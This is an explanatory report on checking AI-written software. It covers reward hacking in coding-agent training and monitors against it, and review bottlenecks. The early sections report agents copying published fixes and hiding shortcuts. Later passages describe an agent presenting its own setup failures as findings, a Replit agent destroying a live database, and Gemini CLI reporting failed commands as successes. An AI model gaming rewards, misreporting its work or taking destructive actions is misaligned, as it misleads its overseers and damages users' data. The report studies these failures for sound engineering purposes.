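Some of the tasks that use tests to check fixes for issues in existing projects were themselves defective. One task's description was only "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Using an agent to remove unclear or mismatched tasks improved later training on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Tasks that a model never solved were more often defective, so an unsolved task may be broken rather than hard.

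Models took shortcuts even on good tasks. In 4.3 per cent of runs, the agent fetched the published fix or a copy of it. Of these runs, 72.3 per cent passed the tests, compared with 60.0 per cent of all runs. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each run and lowers the reward for shortcuts, and regularly updated the list of shortcuts. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and its last row is the sum of the two above it.

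| Share of runs (%) | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Took a flagged shortcut | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests, in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. But the monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts, so a model that had learned to hide them would have an equally low count. Some of the gain in the third row may also come from tasks that the unmonitored model could have solved without shortcuts.

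An automated judge of web pages that saw only code and screenshots ranked eight models much as people did, but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. Models trained against such judges learned to write longer code, which raised their scores. An interactive judge instead plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a browser, and scores the code along with recordings of the result. Training with it gave higher test scores without the growth in code length. A model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 after it was trained on attempts that the interactive judge had picked as the best of four.

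**User feedback on everyday programming.** The team collected 125,528 work sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. After the opening requests, only 3.5 per cent of replies were positive and 20.0 per cent were negative, since people rarely praise work that is merely correct. A model trained towards responses that users liked and away from those they rejected scored 59.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2 per cent after ordinary training on the same sessions. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1 and 14.8 per cent.

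Another evaluator is an agent that grades whole projects. It turns a specification into a checklist, tests the finished project and gives it a score. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or dismissed failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4 per cent of cases, up from 57.9, but adding still more rules lowered the figure to 59.6. A model trained on 9,139 examples that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples, good and bad, raised the score to 24.8 but took more computation.

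### Does every fixed reward wear out?

The Qwen Team concludes from this work that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the policy is the model in training. The team argues that every checker only approximates what the user wants, and that a stronger model gets better at finding the places where the two differ. Developers must therefore keep improving the checker along with the model.

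Two of the experiments support part of this, because in each a fixed reward failed as a model learned. In one, without the monitor, the model's pass rate could stay high while its honest successes fell sharply late in training. In the other, the judges that could not interact with a page rewarded needless length.

These results don't show that every fixed reward must fail. The monitoring experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, but it had no run with a fixed list of shortcuts, so it can't show whether the updates mattered. The interactive judge was also a fixed reward, and it remained effective throughout its run. The paper leaves training an evaluator together with the model it judges to future work. Zhang's small models did not exploit their weak tests more as training continued.

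Formal proof is the clearest exception. Lean's kernel does not become more likely to accept an invalid proof when a stronger model writes it, so a fixed check can keep working where people have settled on a complete specification. The Qwen Team's argument applies to the rest of software, where the checker has to infer part of what the software is meant to do. There the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's, that it is worth looking regularly for new exploits.

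### Training models to build checkers and find bugs

Developers can train a model directly to check software when they can score its checks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for scripts that test whether an agent has fixed an issue. The agent that writes these scripts starts from a real pull request and can switch the project between its faulty and repaired versions. Its script must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.

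A script could meet this condition by searching the source files for a line from the repair, without running anything. A language model therefore inspects each script and rejects any that do this. Letting the agent test and revise its scripts raised the success rate on one set of pull requests from 82.6 to 94 per cent.

The team then trained a Qwen model on successful attempts. On 320 other pull requests, it built a valid script 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is two tasks, but the trained model is cheaper to run. Of the scripts that distinguished the two versions, about 5 per cent of the trained model's were shams, compared with about 8 per cent of Claude's.

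The project produced 807,693 tasks from almost 53,000 codebases. Training on successful solutions to them raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.3 to over 61 per cent. The trained checker therefore mainly supplied more rewards for writing code. Its scripts can tell one faulty version from one repaired version, but this does not guarantee that they reject other wrong repairs. The team also reports that some tests do not match their task descriptions.

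Other researchers train the writer and the tester together. Sol-Ver used one model for both roles and learned from their agreement. *RM-RF* (2026) describes two more systems. In CURE, a coder and a tester learn from each other without a correct reference program, while in UTRL they compete.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, also use two competing models. They argue that a single model that could see its own code would write trivial tests for it and collect easy rewards. With separate models, the tester can safely read the code and look for its weak points. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester's reward is

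$$R=\tfrac12 V+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}}+1}{2}.$$

$V$ is the share of the tester's tests that are valid, $P_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously failed tests that the code now passes, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the share of new tests that it passes. If four of five tests are valid, and the code passes 90 per cent of the old tests but half of the new ones, the tester's reward is $0.4+0.35=0.75$. Training became unstable when the researchers rewarded only difficulty, and the tests became trivial when they rewarded only validity.

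In one case the coder had to write a program to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The program mishandled repeated answers, a bug the human-written tests had missed. The tester learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed it.

Both skills improved. The 7-billion-parameter coder's average score rose from 68.4 to 70.7 per cent, slightly above the 70.4 per cent it reached when trained on human-written tests. For the tester, test accuracy rose from 28.7 to 37.2 per cent, but the share of planted errors caught rose only from 51.3 to 53.1 per cent, so it had mainly learned to write correct tests. The method also requires a correct solution to every problem, which a team building new software does not have.

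A checker can be rewarded for finding disagreements between solutions, which does not require knowing the expected answers. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* trains a checker to write a program that generates valid inputs on which two solutions give different results. When the results differ, at least one solution must be wrong, though the difference does not show which.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model to plant bugs and another to repair them. The bug maker gets the highest reward for bugs that the fixer repairs on only some attempts, so the bugs become harder as the fixer improves. This gives a steady supply of known bugs, but it rewards the fixer for repairing them rather than for noticing them.

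*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) directly rewards a model for finding bugs. The model sees a short program and either says it is correct or gives an input on which it fails. Running that input on a reference solution shows whether the counterexample is valid. The researchers made 7,358 faulty programs, each by changing one place in a correct solution. Half of the training cases are correct programs, so the model can't do well by reporting a bug every time.

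The size of the reward affects whether the model should report a bug. A valid counterexample earns $r$, and answering "correct" earns 0.3 whether or not the program is correct. Before training, 61 per cent of the model's counterexamples were valid. At that rate, with $r=0.4$, reporting a bug would earn 0.24 on average even if a bug were certain to exist, which is less than the reward for answering "correct". With $r=1$, reporting would earn more on average if the model put the probability of a bug at about one half or higher. The paper uses the scheme to study when training teaches a model to bluff. A developer who wants an honest checker can reward "correct" only when the program is correct.

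Letting a model reward itself is riskier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model that grades its own answers can learn to approve almost everything. In a simple version of this training, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. The maths models that learned to judge avoided this because their verdicts were scored against known answers.

### What to ask about a model's training

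Someone choosing a model should ask whether its developer trained it to check software, and on which task. Practice at writing tests may not help it review a pull request. The training cases should have included correct programs as well as faulty ones, or the model may have learned to flag every program as faulty. The source of the labels also matters, because a model trained on labels from weak tests can miss the same bugs those tests missed.

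The developer should be able to say how it looked for shortcuts and whether a different checker scored the final results. A high pass rate on the tests used in training is weak evidence of a model's ability, as the monitoring experiment showed. If the developer has published none of this, the buyer can still measure false acceptances and false rejections on its own code.

Developers can find many of the weak tests before training a model. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and counted those that passed the training tests but failed a stronger suite. Tasks with many such solutions later produced most of the false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). Such checks are worth the effort, since an audit Zhang cites found that at least a quarter of the tasks examined in two public training collections had tests that accepted a wrong solution.

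During training, the developer should regularly score the model with trusted tests that never affect its reward. If the training score rises while the trusted-test score stays flat or falls, people should read a sample of the successful runs before training continues. The developer should measure the checker's false rejections again after every change to it.

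## Deciding how much checking to leave to the system

An organisation that uses coding agents can decide, for each kind of change, which checks must happen before release and which of those need a person. This gives it options between checking everything itself and trusting the agents completely. The decision is urgent because agents have sped up writing code much more than checking it.

### When writing speeds up and review does not

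Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University measured this effect in 2026 using records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering work. The records cover more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees. They run from 2021 to March 2026 and contain 300 million events, such as pull requests and commits (saved sets of changes), according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

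TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes how Chen and Stratton used GitHub activity and direct measures of AI use to determine when each company adopted agents. They then compared the change at companies that had adopted agents with the change over the same period at companies that had not, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If review time rose by four days at the adopters and by half a day elsewhere, they would attribute three and a half days of the increase to the agents.

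| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submission to merging | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Almost doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed features | No significant change |

The average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. This includes the time a pull request waits before anyone looks at it. The number of open pull requests is roughly the number arriving each day multiplied by the days each stays open. With 23 per cent more arriving and each staying open 49 per cent longer, a company would have about 83 per cent more open at any moment.

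The features did not become larger or more complex, so the extra code did not go into more ambitious work. But the result was not statistically significant, so a modest increase is still possible. Companies also chose when to adopt agents, and those that adopted early may have differed in other ways. By the end of the study, 95 per cent had adopted them, which left few companies for comparison.

Review may not be the only constraint. Commenting on a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that teams might be spending the time they saved on extra testing, or using agents mainly for low-risk maintenance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in open-source projects merged slightly faster than people's. This can be consistent with the study's result, because agents' changes in those projects were smaller, and many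 small changes can slow down a company's review queue even if each one is quick to review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that AI increased coding more than it increased finished software. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows how strong this effect is. If AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ both start at 1 and count equally, output is

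$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $H$ stays the same, doubling $A$ raises output by 21 per cent, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights produce such a ceiling.

Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, described the same shift in June 2026. She said that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the team's bottlenecks, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Chen and Stratton advise companies to invest in review capacity, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports. AI reviewers are an obvious way to add it. By March 2026, 80 per cent of the companies used them, but the AI reviewers wrote only about 23 per cent of review comments.

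### Better review and more escaped bugs

Suppose a team merges $N$ changes a month with an average of $d$ bugs in each, and its reviewers have recall $r$. The number of bugs that escape is

$$N\,d\,(1-r).$$

On CRBugBench, recall rose from 47.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 per cent with Opus 5, so the share of bugs that escaped fell from 52.3 to 28.1 per cent. If nothing else changes, as many bugs will escape as before once output grows by a factor of $0.523/0.281$, or about 1.86. A team that merges 200 changes a month, containing 20 bugs, would go from 10.5 escaped bugs a month to 5.6. If it then used the time saved to merge 400 changes a month, 11.2 bugs would escape.

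The average company in Chen and Stratton's study had 23 per cent more pull requests, which is well below that point, so better review would still cut its escaped bugs by about a third. A company that triples its output would have 61 per cent more escaped bugs, even though each change would be less likely to contain one. Customers are affected by the total number of bugs, so a team should limit escaped bugs per month as well as the share of changes that contain one.

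The result also depends on $d$. If the average change contained twice as many bugs, more would escape even if output didn't grow. The near doubling in pull requests sent back for changes doesn't show that this has happened, since reviewers also return code over style or missing explanations. But a team that tracks only the volume of changes and the quality of its reviewer could easily miss an increase in bugs per change.

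### Sorting changes by the harm a bug would do

People cannot read everything carefully, so they should read the changes where a mistake would cost most. Let $c$ be the cost of a human review, $p$ the chance that a change has a bug, $r$ the recall of the automatic checks, and $h$ the share of the remaining bugs that a person would find. The review pays for itself when an escaped bug costs more than

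$$\frac{c}{p\,(1-r)\,h}.$$

If a human review costs 30 euros, one change in ten has a bug, the automatic checks catch 70 per cent of bugs and the reviewer finds half of the rest, the review is worth paying for when a missed bug would cost more than 2,000 euros. If the reviewer finds only a tenth of the rest, that threshold rises to 10,000 euros. A reviewer who starts from an agent's findings could plausibly find that few, because the developers in Tufano's experiment added little to the review they were given.

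Some harm has no sensible price. A team can restore a broken page in minutes, but it cannot take back customers' addresses once someone has published them. Whether the team can undo the damage should therefore count for as much as the likely cost. For the online shop, the classes might look like this:

| Change | Plausible bad outcome | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout of the staff page | A button in the wrong place | Existing tests and an agent's review | Undo if staff complain |
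| A new sales report | Wrong totals mislead the owner | The above, and held-out tests with totals worked out by hand | Compare with the accounts for a month |
| Refund limits and staff permissions | The shop pays out money it does not owe | The above, a proof of the central rule, and a person's independent review | Release to a few staff first, with an alert on refund totals |
| Converting stored customer records | Permanent loss of data | The above, a trial on a copy, and approval by a second person | Keep a tested backup and compare every record |

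The team also has to decide who or what assigns the class. An agent can do it with little effort, but if it misunderstands a change, it may both write the wrong code and choose the wrong class. A fixed rule based on the files and data a change touches is safer, if it follows connections between files. For example, a small edit to a currency function used by the sales report belongs in the same class as refund changes if the refund code also uses that function. Large changes, mixed changes and bug fixes should move up a class, since agents miss more bugs in them.

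When a serious bug turns up in a change classed as low risk, the classification rule has failed, and the team should correct the rule as well as the bug. Steady growth in the highest-risk class is a less obvious warning. If half of all changes need careful human review, people will start approving them without reading them properly.

### Choosing checks that miss different bugs

Suppose two reviewers each find 70 per cent of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss a given bug with probability $0.3\times0.3=0.09$, so together they find 91 per cent. If they miss exactly the same bugs, together they still find 70 per cent, and the second reviewer adds only cost. For cases in between, let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The combined recall is

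$$0.91-0.21\,\rho.$$

AI reviewers often find mostly the same bugs as one another. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 per cent of the bugs in CRBugBench. Three independent reviews with that recall would find about 92 per cent, but Yang and colleagues' three merged reviews found about 61 per cent. Merging may have dropped some correct findings, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Reviewers can miss the same bugs without copying each other. Suppose half of all bugs are visible in the changed lines and the other half appear only when parts of the program run together. Each reviewer finds 95 per cent of the visible bugs and 45 per cent of the hidden ones, an average of 70 per cent. Two such reviewers working separately would find about 85 per cent of all bugs, rather than the 91 per cent expected if every bug were equally hard to find, because both often miss the hidden ones.

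If a set of integration tests replaces the second reviewer, it might find 30 per cent of the visible bugs but 70 per cent of the hidden ones. The tests would have a recall of only 50 per cent, yet together with the first reviewer they would find 90 per cent of all the bugs. When choosing another checker, a team should therefore measure what share it finds of the bugs that the existing checks miss. The team can do this by running the new checker and the existing ones on the same set of known bugs and recording which bugs each finds.

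Checks tend to differ most when they use different evidence. A test runs the program, a proof covers inputs nobody tried, and a person may know why the owner wanted the feature. Two models that read the same diff and the same explanation from its author tend to differ much less. Extra checkers also add false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound changes and either can block a change, together they will block up to 10 per cent of sound changes.

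More checking can also improve code less than using the same amount of computation to write more attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, faster or more secure, then tested ten techniques on four models with equal numbers of model calls. The simplest alternative was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes several programs and a ranking rule picks one. The rule relied mainly on a static analyser, a tool that looks for known bad patterns without running the code.

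With 4, 8 or 16 calls, best-of-n matched or beat a separate reviewer agent, self-revision, planning, retrieval and prompts asking for better code in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking rule did not optimise. Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On their main target, 51 did better than a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did clearly worse than best-of-n. Much of the benefit that developers attribute to a clever procedure may therefore come from the extra computation.

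With best-of-n on both Gemma models, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of attempts grew. A rule that mostly rewards tidy code can select a tidy but incorrect program, so a team should rank programs first by how they perform on good tests.

Another common technique sends the analyser's warnings back to the model until they disappear. It beat best-of-n only on the analyser's count of problems, and a language-model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. On HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, it reduced the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. That loss may not occur in other work, since no technique significantly changed correctness on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. Still, if warnings fall month after month but escaped bugs do not, the team has probably optimised its process to reduce warnings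 rather than bugs.

A team needs a separate security check, whatever else it buys. In Kadam's tests on whole codebases, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks.

### Deciding who supplies the right answer

Every check depends on a source of the right answer, and the best source varies with the change. If an agent rewrites a function to make it faster, the old version can supply the expected results, though any bugs it already had will carry over into them. For a sales report, the team can compare the figures with the bank's records. A new refund rule has no such source, so the owner has to provide worked examples before the agent starts, including awkward ones such as an employee splitting a refund in two. A separate model can write further tests from the request with little effort, but it may misread the request in the same way as the first model.

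Leaving both the work and its interpretation to one agent is risky. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew what a normal run looked like would have had good reason to suspect the setup.

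The two best models in that round met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average, but every task would still have gone back for revision. Someone had to find out which parts were wrong, so people could not skip 65 per cent of the checking.

Epoch tested six newer models in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index. Teams should therefore try a model on their own tasks before giving it more freedom, however well it scores on benchmarks.

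Hong and colleagues found that, in the earlier round, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, the model included too much information to communicate clearly, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. A person should therefore have the final say on matters such as page layout.

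If an agent often changes a test and the program in the same pull request, the test is no longer an independent check on the program, and the team should require approval for changes to the test. Another bad sign is a run of complaints that engineers close because the software "works as specified". The checks are working in those cases, but the specification is missing something users need.

### Measuring what gets through

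A merged change may not do what its author promised. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' pull requests that were meant to make software faster, and reran 30 of the merged ones. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover. Some of those differences may be harmless, and 30 is a small sample, but a team that counted merged changes as successes would have missed both the shortfalls in speed and the changes in behaviour. Only 11 per cent of the fixes in the wider study included a performance test or benchmark.

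A team can count escaped bugs by tracing each fault in production back to the change that caused it and recording the change's class, its author and the checks it passed. This count misses bugs that nobody reports. It also makes recent months look better than they were, because some bugs take months to appear. For example, a bug in the yearly accounts may not appear until December.

A team can fill part of this gap by having people audit a random sample of the changes that agents approved alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent contain a serious bug, auditors would have to examine about 300 changes and find none. If they recognise only half of the serious bugs, they would need about 600. A team that audits 20 changes a month would take about 15 months to examine 300. Auditing therefore works for ordinary bugs, but it cannot show that disastrous ones are rare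 enough. This is a reason to keep strong checks on the kinds of change that could do the most harm, even when the record is good.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives another estimate of the total number of bugs. If one finds $a$ bugs, the other finds $b$, and $m$ are the same, the total is roughly $ab/m$, provided their misses are independent. Suppose the two reviewers who both struggle with hidden bugs check code with 100 bugs. Each finds 70, and about 55 are the same. The formula gives a total of 89. Since the reviewers have found 85 between them, that would leave only four, but 15 actually remain. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so a team should treat it as a minimum.

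Planted bugs help to check the measurements. If the reviewers catch nearly all of them but customers keep reporting faults, the planted bugs are too easy or of the wrong kind. If the number of reported bugs suddenly drops to zero while output is growing, the reporting may have broken.

### Widening and narrowing an agent's freedom

A team should decide in advance what results would justify giving agents more freedom, because people are tempted to lower the standard when the review queue is long. For example, it might let agents merge changes to sales reports without human review after reviewers have checked 100 such changes in a row and found no serious problems that the automatic checks missed. It should extend this permission to one class of changes at a time.

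Epoch's experience with charts is a modest example. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed the task from its evaluation and now partly automates that step. A person can quickly see whether such a chart is acceptable, so little is at risk if the model gets one wrong. Mistakes in refund permissions are harder to spot and can do more harm.

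The rule for bringing back human review has to allow for chance. If a team accepts an average of one minor escaped bug a month in some class, and bugs arrive independently, it will see two or more in about a quarter of months even if nothing has changed. It would see four or more in only about 2 per cent of months, so four is a reasonable threshold for bringing back review. For the most harmful classes, a single serious bug should be enough. A new model, prompt or set of tools should also send the agent back to a trial period, because its earlier record may no longer apply.

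Some human review should continue even where the team does not require it. Once people stop reading a class of changes, the team no longer knows what they would have caught, and it loses its best evidence that skipping required review is still justified. StrongDM's rule that people must not review code gives up this evidence completely. A company with such a rule has to rely on held-out tests, planted bugs and production monitoring to find what its agents miss. To show that the approach works, it would need to count escaped bugs and their cost, ideally in comparison with a similar team that kept its reviewers, because the rule itself is not evidence. Open-source developers have moved in the other direction and now review most of the agent-written changes they merge.

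Stories of damage by AI need the same care as stories of success. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* recounts a 12-day experiment in which the investor Jason Lemkin tried to build an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools. On the ninth day, the agent destroyed a live database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. This was a serious failure, but the agent did the damage by acting on live data, so reviewing its code more carefully might not have prevented it, while keeping the agent away from the live database would have.

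The same article describes Google's Gemini CLI losing a user's files after trying to move them to a folder that did not exist. The model treated the failed commands as successful, then wrote a dramatic admission of incompetence. Such an admission is only generated text, so investigators should rely on the record of commands instead.

An outage soon after a company adopts coding agents is weaker evidence still, because software also fails without them. To link the two, investigators need to know which change caused the outage, who or what wrote it, and which checks it passed. The company's account matters because the company usually has the only complete records, but it may have reasons to blame or excuse the AI. Until those facts are available, another team can use reports of the outage to test its own defences by asking whether the same change would have got past them and how quickly the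 team could have undone it.
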